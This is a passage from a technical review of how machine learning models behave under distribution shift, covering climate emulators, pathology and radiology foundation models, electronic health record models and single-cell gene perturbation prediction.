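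Simulating a climate with triple the carbon dioxide is interpolation here. The heating effect of carbon dioxide grows roughly with the logarithm of its concentration, so tripling it equals 1.58 doublings, which is between the one and two doublings in the training data. The simulated ocean was also as warm as one would expect for that much carbon dioxide, as in every training example.

ACE2-SOM did less well when carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year to four times its starting level. Its near-surface temperatures followed SHiELD's, but its stratosphere jumped from one state to another. Clark and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate ranges of carbon dioxide with typical stratospheric conditions instead of learning how the stratosphere changes over six hours.

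An abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide exposed the same weakness throughout the atmosphere. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warms gradually because the ocean beneath it is still cool. In ACE2-SOM, it reached the temperature of the settled climate in about 90 days. The simulated air gained heat that had not come from the ocean or from space, which violates the conservation of energy. All the carbon dioxide concentrations were within the trained range, but the combination of a cool ocean and an atmosphere with four times the carbon dioxide was new to the model.

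An emulator's documentation may state that it covers carbon dioxide concentrations up to four times today's. A user also needs to know which ocean temperatures accompanied those concentrations in the training data, and whether the data included climates that were still changing.

### Varying the ocean and carbon dioxide separately

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, repaired the fault by changing the training data. They ran nine new SHiELD simulations, each five years long, in which the ocean warmed by 1 K per year. Every 30 days they reset the carbon dioxide concentration to

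$$X = 2^{n} X_0$$

with n drawn at random between −2 and 2. The central value X₀ was one, two or four times the 1997 level, depending on the simulation. Concentrations could therefore be anywhere from a quarter of that level to 16 times it, whatever the temperature of the ocean.

The new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, trained on 30 years of these simulations, 30 years of historical ones and 30 years of settled climates with one, two and four times the carbon dioxide. Its total of 90 years compares with 120 for ACE2-SOM and about 132 for the SHiELD version of ACE2. To test whether the new simulations made the difference, the team also trained the same architecture on 90 years of data without them.

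| Test | Earlier ACE model | New architecture, old kinds of data | ACE2S-SHiELD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical ocean, carbon dioxide fixed at 1979 level | Far too little warming | Reasonable near the surface, stratosphere too cold | Accurate |
| Ocean 4 K warmer, carbon dioxide as in the past | Land cools | Somewhat better, still wrong | Accurate, with a typical error of 0.22 K |
| Carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled | Atmosphere adjusts within about 90 days | Slower, but wrong even after ten years | Accurate |

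The middle column makes the result convincing because the amount of data was the same and only its variety differed. The team also tried forcing the model to conserve energy. This helped somewhat without the new simulations but made little difference with them, because the model then nearly conserved energy on its own. ACE2S-SHiELD+ did about as well as its predecessors on the tasks they already did well.

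The repair added conditions like those in the tests to the training data, so it does not show that the model can extrapolate. The new simulations paired an ocean up to about 5 K warmer with carbon dioxide concentrations around today's, so the 4 K test was no longer a new kind of condition. The model had also trained on sudden jumps in carbon dioxide before it was tested on a quadrupling. The experiment shows that a developer who knows which combination is missing can fill the gap with a modest amount of well-chosen data, much as adding sketches to CLIP's training set restored its accuracy on sketches.

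ACE2S-SHiELD+ has no separate inputs for methane or aerosols, which can rise or fall independently of carbon dioxide, and its sea ice repeats the same yearly cycle however warm the climate gets. Three of four 1,000-year simulations were stable, but in the fourth the stratosphere changed abruptly in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 K in about eight years. The new simulations do not seem to be the main cause of this jump.

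The method also works only for emulating a physics-based simulation, because it requires resetting carbon dioxide every 30 days, which is impossible in the real atmosphere. An emulator trained on a simulation also learns the simulation's errors. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Zhang (2026) compared emulators with their training data. From 2001 to 2010, SHiELD produced 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days over land as ERA5, depending on the threshold. The version of ACE2 trained on SHiELD had the same excess, while the version trained on ERA5 had about the right number.

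Training on the historical record gives a more realistic present climate but does not separate the causes of warming. Developers can separate them by training on simulations, but the model then reproduces the simulator's biases.

Zhang also found an error that originated in the emulators. Wet soil cools the air for weeks as the water evaporates, and dry soil lets the air heat up, but none of the ACE2 models tracks soil moisture. In ERA5 and SHiELD, summer evaporation is related to rain that fell two to four weeks earlier. The ACE2 models retained only 17–23% of that relationship. This error could affect projections of droughts and heatwaves, even when an emulator's average temperatures look right.

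### Keeping some of the equations

Hybrid models combine physical equations with learned parts. In Google's NeuralGCM, which Hakim and Agrawal used to generate extreme hurricanes, the equations describe the motion of the atmosphere, and a neural network handles processes such as clouds and radiation. Since the equations still hold in a warmer world, the model should have less to extrapolate.

*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tested a hybrid model by warming the ocean uniformly in 36-year simulations and compared the results with those of seven physics-based models.

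| Change per kelvin of ocean warming | Physics-based models, +4 K | NeuralGCM, +2 K | NeuralGCM, +4 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | 1.05 K | 0.97 K | 0.75 K |
| Precipitation | 3.44% | 4.20% | 4.08% |

At +2 K, NeuralGCM's temperature response was close to that of the physics-based models. At +4 K, it produced about 3.0 K of warming in total instead of 4.2 K, which is a large shortfall but a far better result than cooling over land. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak warming to missing feedbacks from the land. The size of the shortfall depends on the set-up, since in one-year simulations the response at +4 K was 0.89 K per kelvin.

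Higher up, NeuralGCM made an error much like ACE2's, cooling the tropical lower stratosphere too much when the ocean warmed. In the observed record, the stratosphere cooled mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and falling ozone, neither of which is an input to NeuralGCM. The network had probably learned to associate a warm ocean with a cold stratosphere. The equations of motion could not prevent this because they do not determine how air absorbs and emits radiation. The winds were affected as well, and the southern jet stream moved towards the equator, whereas in the physics-based models it moved towards the pole.

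The evidence on how well NeuralGCM reproduces past warming is mixed. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) concludes that NeuralGCM matches or outperforms physics-based models on regional trends overall. But the model misses how warming over land varies with height. Like physics-based models, it also fails to reproduce the drying of the south-western United States and South America. Henn and colleagues found that NeuralGCM captured the strong warming after 2014 better than several purely learned models did. In Zhang's simulations, however, it warmed only a third as fast as ERA5. Henn's and Zhang's studies used different versions of the model and different ocean data, and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

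Some purely learned models also do fairly well. In the same comparison as NeuralGCM, ArchesWeatherGen and DLESyM responded more realistically to a uniformly warmer ocean than the newer ACE2 did, although all three had trained on reanalysis without carbon dioxide. This suggests that architecture matters too. DLESyM's result needs some caution because its developers fill in ocean temperatures over land, and the experiment warmed those values too. The model may therefore have received part of the response it was meant to predict as an input.

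A more targeted approach is to add the physics that the learned model lacks. Clark and colleagues describe work by Mahesh and colleagues, who calculated from physics how carbon dioxide heats and cools clear air, and added the result to ACE's prediction at every step. With the ocean temperature fixed, the combined model produced the expected changes in rainfall and evaporation after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. It is still unknown whether it would work in long simulations in which the ocean can warm.

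In CliMA, another hybrid, the choice of which parts to learn from data depends partly on whether today's climate already covers future conditions. Snow is a good candidate for learning because the present range of latitudes and altitudes probably includes the temperatures and humidity that snow will be exposed to in a warmer world. But the concentration of carbon dioxide is nearly the same everywhere, so today's observations include no example of an atmosphere with twice as much. CliMA therefore calculates radiation from physical equations.

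## Reading medical images from unfamiliar hospitals

A pathology laboratory's methods affect how its images look. Technicians preserve a tissue sample, cut it into thin sections, stain the sections and scan them. The usual stain, haematoxylin and eosin, turns cell nuclei blue or purple and most other tissue pink, but the shades depend on the reagents and the procedure. Scanners also differ in colour and sharpness. These differences form a hospital signature, a pattern that identifies where an image came from but carries no information about the patient's disease. According to *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026), deep learning models are sensitive to variation in tissue processing, staining and scanning.

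Most pathology foundation models are encoders that process a slide in small patches. A developer then trains a classifier, often a very simple one, on the features they produce. Even encoders trained on more than a million slides may still pick up differences in staining, because pretraining without labels rewards a model for capturing whatever recurs in the images, including a laboratory's shade of pink as well as tumours.

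### Measuring how strongly features encode the hospital

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres to measure how much of the signature remains in the features. A logistic regression trained on the features identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only about 69–83%. Cancer type may be harder to identify partly because some patches contain too little detail to show which organ they came from.

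The team also measured whether patches with similar features tend to share a cancer type or a centre. For each patch i, they found the k = 50 patches with the most similar features, and counted how many had the same cancer type y and how many came from the same centre c. The Robustness Index is the ratio of the two totals:

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)}$$

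A score above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Even features with no information would score about 1, because two randomly chosen patches in this dataset are as likely to share a cancer type as a centre.

The following invented counts show the calculation for the ten nearest neighbours of one patch. The real index adds up the counts for all patches before dividing.

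| Neighbours | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cancer, same hospital | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Same cancer, other hospital | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Other cancer, same hospital | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Other cancer, other hospital | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness Index | 5/8 = 0.63 | 8/5 = 1.6 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| PathoROB's version | 1/5 = 0.2 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0/2 = 0 |

Model 3 scores 0.8 even though none of its neighbours comes from another hospital. Neighbours that match in both respects add to both totals, which pulls the ratio towards 1. For their benchmark PathoROB, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, use a version that counts only neighbours matching in exactly one respect:

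$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

SO is the number of neighbours that have the same tissue class but come from another hospital, and OS is the number that have a different class but come from the same hospital. This version runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means that tissue class has more influence than hospital. The two versions are easy to confuse, and a score of 0.9 is poor on the first but very good on the second.

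### Twenty models compared

Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models on PathoROB, which covers 28 classes of tissue and cancer from 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in all of them. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and correlated at 0.692 with the amount of training data. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of PathoROB's developers work, adds that models trained on images together with text reports were among the best.

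More data therefore tends to help, but there are large exceptions. Phikon-v2 trained on about ten times as many patches as its predecessor, Phikon, yet *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* gives them almost the same average score, 0.469 and 0.476. Midnight-12k was pretrained on 12,000 slides and scores 0.759, about the same as UNI2-h, which was pretrained on more than 350,000. Domain contamination may have helped Midnight-12k, because its pretraining slides came from an archive that also supplied one of PathoROB's datasets.

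Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out a flaw in PathoROB's index as well. On its Camelyon dataset, which contains lymph-node patches from two Dutch hospitals, only 10–46% of patches had any neighbour that counted towards the score. The share depended on the model, so the index effectively scored each model on different patches. Grisi and colleagues instead calculate a margin for every patch:

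$$m_i = \frac{d_{OS}(i) - d_{SO}(i)}{d_{OS}(i) + d_{SO}(i)}$$

Here d_SO is the average distance from patch i to the five nearest patches of the same tissue class from another hospital, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest patches of a different class from the same hospital. If these distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.2, which means the patch is closer to different tissue from its own hospital than to the same tissue from another hospital.

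Every model had some patches with negative margins. On Camelyon, 12.9% of patches had a margin of zero or less with Virchow2, and 99.3% did with Hibou-L, even though Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides. This problem differs from GPT-4V's near-chance score on tumour patches, because all 20 models could tell tumour from normal tissue with about 93% balanced accuracy or better.

The comparison also included DINOv2-B, a general model pretrained on ordinary photographs. Its median margin was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it was slightly worse than all of them at recognizing tumours. So pretraining on tissue seems to have made models better at recognizing tumours without reliably making them less sensitive to the hospital.

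### When the signature changes the diagnosis

An encoded hospital signature does not necessarily affect predictions. If a disease is equally common at every hospital in the training data, using the hospital as a cue does not help a classifier. de Jong and colleagues considered this objection but doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the signature from the biology, because hospitals also treat different patients.

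In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) show when the objection holds. They trained linear classifiers to detect tumours from the features of nine models, using patches from the two Camelyon hospitals. Each training set had 30,000 patches, half of them with tumours, but they varied how many of the tumour patches came from each hospital. In the test set, all the normal patches came from the first hospital and all the tumour patches came from the second.

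When tumours were equally common in the training data from both hospitals, accuracy was above 90%, even though a similar classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly. The objection is therefore right for balanced data. Accuracy was much lower when 83% of the first hospital's training patches and 17% of the second's showed tumours. When all the tumours came from the first hospital, accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

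That last condition is extreme, because nothing in the training data shows whether the labels refer to the tumour or the hospital. This is a bias in the task data, and by Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule, pretraining does not correct such biases. Pretraining may still affect how readily a classifier learns the wrong cue. Virchow and UNI did somewhat better than older models at intermediate levels of imbalance. In similar experiments by Grisi and colleagues, models with higher median margins lost less performance, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at the training hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. PathoROB's index predicted the losses at the training hospitals about as well, so either measure can help shortlist models.

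Pathologists diagnose from whole slides, and Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* that errors on single patches do not cancel out over the thousands in a slide. They trained slide-level classifiers on data from two hospitals at a time, gradually strengthened the correlation between hospital and diagnosis, and tested the classifiers on slides with no such correlation. Across six encoders and four datasets, balanced accuracy generally fell as the correlation in the training data rose, much as it had for Zech's pneumonia networks. CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders pretrained on images with text, held up well on a breast cancer dataset.

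BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue. A developer can check for this risk before training by tabulating diagnoses by hospital and scanner.

A signature can also do harm without any such correlation. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites research showing that when a second scanner images the same slides, AUC stays largely stable but the models' probabilities shift. Suppose a classifier flags patches that score above 0.5, and a new scanner lowers every score by 0.1. The ranking of patches, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but the classifier no longer flags a tumour patch that scored 0.55 on the old scanner.

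Evidence from other kinds of tissue is mixed. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that the scanner used for a blood-cell image could be predicted from the features of each of 11 encoders with at least 99% accuracy, and that classifiers trained in one setting did far worse in others. But *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that several models that classify soft-tissue tumours were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining, from which a classifier can learn that colour changes don't affect the diagnosis.

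The strength of a signature alone is also a poor predictor of accuracy. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate biopsies, all from one hospital, so their benchmark measures differences between slides rather than hospitals. Classifiers trained to grade small patches were 72–80% accurate when tested on the same slide and 47–60% accurate on an unfamiliar one. HistoEncoder, which specializes in prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on unfamiliar slides, even though its features also identified the slide most reliably.

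Nine slides are too few for a firm ranking. Tumours also differ between patients, so staining cannot explain the whole gap. The published figures for Virchow2 seem to contain an error. Its two accuracies, 71.8% and 47.2%, differ by 24.6 points, but the paper gives the gap as 20.2.

### Correcting the colours or the features

Stain normalization adjusts the colours of each image to match a reference. The Reinhard method matches the average and spread of the colours, while the Macenko method estimates the colours of the two stains and replaces them with standard ones. After either method, Kömen and colleagues could still identify the hospital with over 97% accuracy on the Camelyon patches for most models, and with over 80% accuracy on lung slides from five sites, so images from different hospitals evidently differ in more than colour. Normalization improved tumour detection when hospital and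 diagnosis were strongly correlated, but accuracy in the most extreme case remained worse than guessing.

Batch correction adjusts the features instead of the image. Its simplest form subtracts each hospital's average from its features, which works only if the averages differ only for technical reasons. Suppose that a feature is 1 for tumours and 0 for normal tissue, and that the second hospital's scanner adds 0.5. Subtracting the averages removes exactly this difference only if both hospitals' samples contain the same proportion of tumours.

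| Patch | Before correction | After, tumours in 50% of patches at both hospitals | After, tumours in 80% at the first and 20% at the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, first hospital | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Normal, first hospital | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Tumour, second hospital | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Normal, second hospital | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The correction removes the scanner's effect completely when the data are balanced, but when the first hospital has a higher tumour rate, it treats that difference as a technical one and leaves tumours from the two hospitals slightly further apart than before. ComBat, a common method that also adjusts the spread of the features, can take known diagnoses into account, but a hospital does not have diagnoses for the patients it wants the model to assess.

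Batch correction has had mixed results in tests. Carretero and colleagues found that ComBat lowered balanced accuracy, measured across all levels of correlation, in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, classifier and dataset. In brain imaging, *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that ComBat only partly reduced how well features predicted the site and left the prediction of diagnoses essentially unchanged.

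In their PathoROB study, Kömen and colleagues found that corrections made after pretraining considerably reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors. But Ebbert and Della Corte note that even stain normalization and batch correction together did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

### Fine-tuning the encoder on matched images

Fine-tuning the encoder itself appears to work better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents a method called SPECTRA. It uses a public dataset, PLISM, that shows the same kinds of tissue with 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. Each training step works as follows:

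1. Choose 900 places in the tissue and two combinations of stain and scanner.
2. Take a patch from the first combination and compare its features with those of all 900 patches from the second.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the patch from the same place becomes the closest match.
4. Do the same for every other patch, in both directions.

All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so the encoder cannot use the signature to find the match and has to use the tissue instead.

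SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. It also improved every model's average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks. The PathoROB gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Calibration got worse for several models, so users who rely on the predicted probabilities should recheck them after fine-tuning.

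The company Waiv reports similar gains in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. Its method raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. On Camelyon, whose hospitals supplied no fine-tuning data, Phikon-v2's score rose from 0.019 to 0.702, but the original Phikon reached only 0.244. As of September 2026, Waiv had not published the method's details, so others could not apply it to their own models.

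### What pretraining adds in radiology

The pathology studies mostly compare pretrained models with each other, so they show little about what pretraining contributes. *nnFoundation* makes a more direct comparison in radiology. It pretrained models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. In the tests under shift, models fine-tuned on one dataset had to outline organs or lesions in another.

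The Dice score measures how well the model's outline A overlaps with the reference outline B:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the model marks 100 points of a scan, an expert marks 120, and 88 of these points are marked by both, the score is (2 × 88)/(100 + 120), or 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives averages over seven pairs of datasets.

| Model | Familiar data | New data | Share retained |
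|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | about 80.5 | 70.4 | 87.4% |
| nnFoundation, convolutional version | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |
| Merlin, an earlier foundation model | 81.4 | 70.5 | 86.7% |
| CURIA, an earlier foundation model | 71.7 | 62.7 | 87.5% |

The 80.5 is calculated from the other two figures in its row. On new data, nnFoundation scored 4.5 points higher than the model trained from scratch, but the share of its score it retained was only 1.4 percentage points higher. If it had retained 87.4%, like the model trained from scratch, it would have scored 0.874 × 84.4 = 73.8. About 3.4 of the 4.5 points therefore come from being better at the task in general, and only about 1.1 from losing less under shift.

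Patients at the new hospital benefit from the full 4.5-point improvement. But there is only slight evidence that pretraining made the model less sensitive to a change of hospital, and the two earlier foundation models show no clear advantage over training from scratch. CURIA retained about the same share of its performance as the from-scratch model but scored almost 8 points lower than it on new data.

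This result is consistent with the failures in pathology, because the seven tests changed the hospital without deliberately tying a diagnosis to a particular hospital. The pretraining data came from 125 sources, so it may also have covered many of the scanner types in the tests, even though the team removed copies of the test scans.

The benefit of pretraining also depended on the task and architecture. In classification, pretraining raised the average AUC of nnFoundation's transformer version by 0.083 but made the convolutional version worse than the same network trained from scratch. Outside partners who fine-tuned the models on their own data generally got better results than they did by training from scratch, especially when they had few labelled scans.

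## Patient records, cells and molecules outside the training data

Even a single hospital's records change over time as doctors adopt new treatments, different patients arrive, and the rules for coding diagnoses change. In October 2015, American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* found that predictions from diagnosis codes got slightly worse from year to year, then much worse after the switch.

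### Testing record models on later years

Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first tests of whether pretraining helps clinical models lose less performance as patient data change over time. They illustrate the problem with Epic's sepsis alarm in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*. Their model, CLMBR, represents a patient's history as a series of days, each with its codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures, and learns by predicting the next day's codes. The team pretrained versions on the Stanford records of 36,000 to 1.8 million patients, the largest set containing 382 million coded events. They then froze the network and trained a logistic regression on its features for each of four tasks. The baseline was a logistic regression on simple features that showed which codes had appeared and how recently.

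In the main test, both models trained on admissions from 2009 to 2012 and had to make predictions for later ones.

| Task | Test years | Loss of AUC, CLMBR | Loss of AUC, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | 2013–2021, average | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

CLMBR had a higher AUC than the baseline before and after the shift on every task except readmission. The study's headline result is that CLMBR's performance fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, while the baseline's fell by 7%. These averages cover the tasks on which the baseline clearly got worse over time, and seem to leave out readmission, where CLMBR's performance fell more than the baseline's.

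Pretraining itself probably contributed to the results, because the same architecture trained from scratch never had a better AUC. Calibration results were less consistent, and CLMBR was sometimes worse calibrated than the baseline. Larger pretraining sets also improved the results, but they included more recent years, so the gain may have come from newer data rather than more data.

### Moving to another hospital or country

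*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) says that record models routinely lose substantial performance when they move between institutions. *TWICE* (2026) shows that such losses can be hard to measure precisely. Its developers built a generative model on intensive care records from one American hospital system, then tested it without recalibration on about 3,900 patients from each of two outside databases. Some of the 17 tasks had fewer than 50 positive cases in an outside database, so their results had wide margins of error.

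Most other tests are easier, because researchers keep the pretrained features but train a new final model on local patients. In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) did this with a later version of CLMBR at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to predict the length of 81,371 stays from information available on the first day. The pretrained features gave an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.705, compared with 0.685 for counts of codes. The median error was about three days with either.

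Although the pretrained features had a small advantage on average, they did worse than counts for patients with several admissions, who had the most history to summarize. The best R² for these patients was 0.618 with the pretrained features and 0.679 with counts. For patients with a single admission, it was 0.797 and 0.726. In a separate test, the team trained on data from earlier years and tested on data from the pandemic onwards. The pretrained features kept their advantage, with an R² of 0.65 compared with 0.608 for counts.

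A more basic obstacle is that hospitals use different codes. The Stanford model recognizes 26,249 codes, and the team in Pavia could match 98% of its own diagnosis codes to them but only 36% of its drug codes. A code absent from the training data is an out-of-support input, and the model usually has to ignore it.

One solution is to replace each code with its written description and use a general language model to turn the text into features. In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with the Stanford record model, first on Stanford patients and then on UK Biobank, a large British health study. Only 16% of the British codes had an equivalent in the record model's vocabulary.

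| Features | AUC, 15 Stanford tasks | AUC, 25 UK Biobank tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford record model | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| General language model | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| General language model, only codes that the record model recognizes | – | 0.743 |
| Counts of codes | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The two columns cover different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure a loss from shift. In the British column, giving both models the same codes removed about half of the language model's lead over the record model. The remaining lead suggests that the language model generalizes slightly better. The language model took almost 22 hours to process the Stanford data, while the record model took six minutes. *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries* (Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) also found that language-model features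 helped a model trained on British records to work in Finland and the United States.

Pretraining on foreign records can help once researchers translate the codes into a shared system, though local records help much more. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) pretrained the same model on different data and then fine-tuned it to predict 11 cancers and cardiovascular diseases in American patients.

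| Pretraining data | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.884 |
| 6 billion Taiwanese tokens, mostly medical codes | 0.898 |
| 100 million American tokens, repeated 60 times | 0.910 |
| The same American tokens repeated 30 times, plus 3 billion Taiwanese ones | 0.912 |

The Taiwanese records gave about half the benefit of the American ones, even though there were 60 times as many. Adding them to the American records raised the average by only 0.002.

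Models that use doctors' notes may transfer between hospitals more easily than models that use codes. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained a language model called Lang1 on web text and notes from New York University's hospitals. They fine-tuned one copy to predict readmission in New York and another to predict it in Boston. On Boston patients, the New York copy's AUC was only 1.2 points lower than the Boston copy's. However, the New York copy had more labelled training examples, which could have offset differences between the hospitals.

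### When a text's source predicts its label

Combining notes from several hospitals can create a shortcut like the one in Zech's pneumonia data. Suppose 60% of notes from a pain clinic mention drug abuse, compared with 20% of those from an intensive care unit. A classifier may learn to treat the clinic's usual phrases as evidence of drug abuse. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this confounding by provenance.

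To measure its effect, they took notes from these two kinds of source and varied the ratio

$$\alpha = \frac{P(y=1 \mid z=1)}{P(y=1 \mid z=0)}$$

where y = 1 means that the note shows signs of drug abuse and z is the source. In the example, α is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. The team trained classifiers at this value and tested them on sets with other values, up to and beyond the point where the second source had more cases than the first. They kept the overall share of positive notes the same in training and testing. They then fitted a line to each classifier's performance against the logarithm of α. A slope of zero would mean that the shift had no effect.

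| Features | Steepness of decline, 20% of notes positive | Steepness of decline, 72% of notes positive |
|---|---|---|
| Which words appear | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.012 | 0.013 |

These results hardly support the claim in Ding and colleagues' abstract that foundation models have some robustness of their own. Llama 2 was only slightly more stable than a list of words, and Sentence-BERT, a smaller language model, was less stable. Ding and colleagues write in their discussion of the results that the foundation models had "no innate advantage". This agrees with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule that pretraining does not correct a bias in the task data. The pretrained features did improve accuracy on one of the study's two datasets.

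A simple statistical correction, called backdoor adjustment, worked better. During training, the classifier receives the source as an extra input, so it has less reason to infer the source from the wording. In use, it makes a prediction for each possible source and averages them:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

If a note would have a 60% chance of being positive if it came from the clinic and 30% if it came from intensive care, and the two sources are equally common, the adjusted probability is the average of the two, 45%. When 20% of notes were positive, this correction reduced Sentence-BERT's slope from 0.035 to 0.005. It made less difference to Llama 2, whose slope was already small.

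The correction requires positive and negative examples from every source, because without them the classifier cannot separate the effect of the source from that of the label. It also averages only over sources in the training data, so it does not adjust for the unfamiliar style of a new hospital.

### Predicting the effect of an untested gene

Unfamiliar cases are usually a problem for hospitals to work around, but biologists often build models specifically to predict them, because they want to know what would happen in experiments that nobody has run.

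Single-cell foundation models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in millions of individual cells. Developers hoped these models could predict how a cell responds to a perturbation, an experiment that makes one or more genes more or less active. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

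Their first test used experiments that had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline simply added the two single effects:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here y₀ is a gene's activity in untreated cells, and y_A and y_B are its activity after each single perturbation, all on a logarithmic scale. If these values are 5, 6 and 5.5, the prediction for both perturbations together is 6.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula.

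The formula cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect of two perturbations differs from the sum of their separate effects. A more complex model should be able to find them, and the experiments contained 5,035 among 124,000 possible cases. But none of the models found interactions better than a second baseline, which assumed that the cell did not change.

The next test covered single genes that were absent from the perturbation training data. None of the deep learning models consistently beat the average response to the perturbations in the training data, or a linear model of the form

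$$Y \approx G W P^{T} + b$$

Y contains the measured responses, with one column for each perturbation. G describes each measured gene by a few numbers, P does the same for each perturbed gene, W connects the two, and b is the average response.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then used the linear model to test what pretraining had contributed. When they took G from two of the foundation models, the linear model beat the average response, but it did not consistently beat the version that took G from the training data alone. When they took P from perturbation experiments on another type of cell, the linear model consistently beat every other method. Its predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two cell types.

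Measurements of untreated cells show which genes are active together, but give little information about how changing one gene would affect another. Perturbation experiments provide that information, much as simulations that varied ocean temperature and carbon dioxide separately provided data on the effect of each for the ACE2 climate emulator.

Other studies mostly support the result. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report that their own simple baseline beat the best deep learning models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports similar findings on four datasets for a related task, predicting the response of unseen groups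 of cells rather than the effect of unseen genes.

The main objection to the 2025 comparison is its choice of measure. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, cites several newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, and describes the question as unsettled. A measure that weights 1,000 genes equally can favour predictions of an average response if most perturbations affect cells in similar ways. A researcher looking for the few genes that respond unusually may need a different measure. The 2025 comparison also used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and cancer cell lines had been deliberately excluded from the pretraining data of at least one of the foundation models.

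### Unfamiliar proteins and drug molecules

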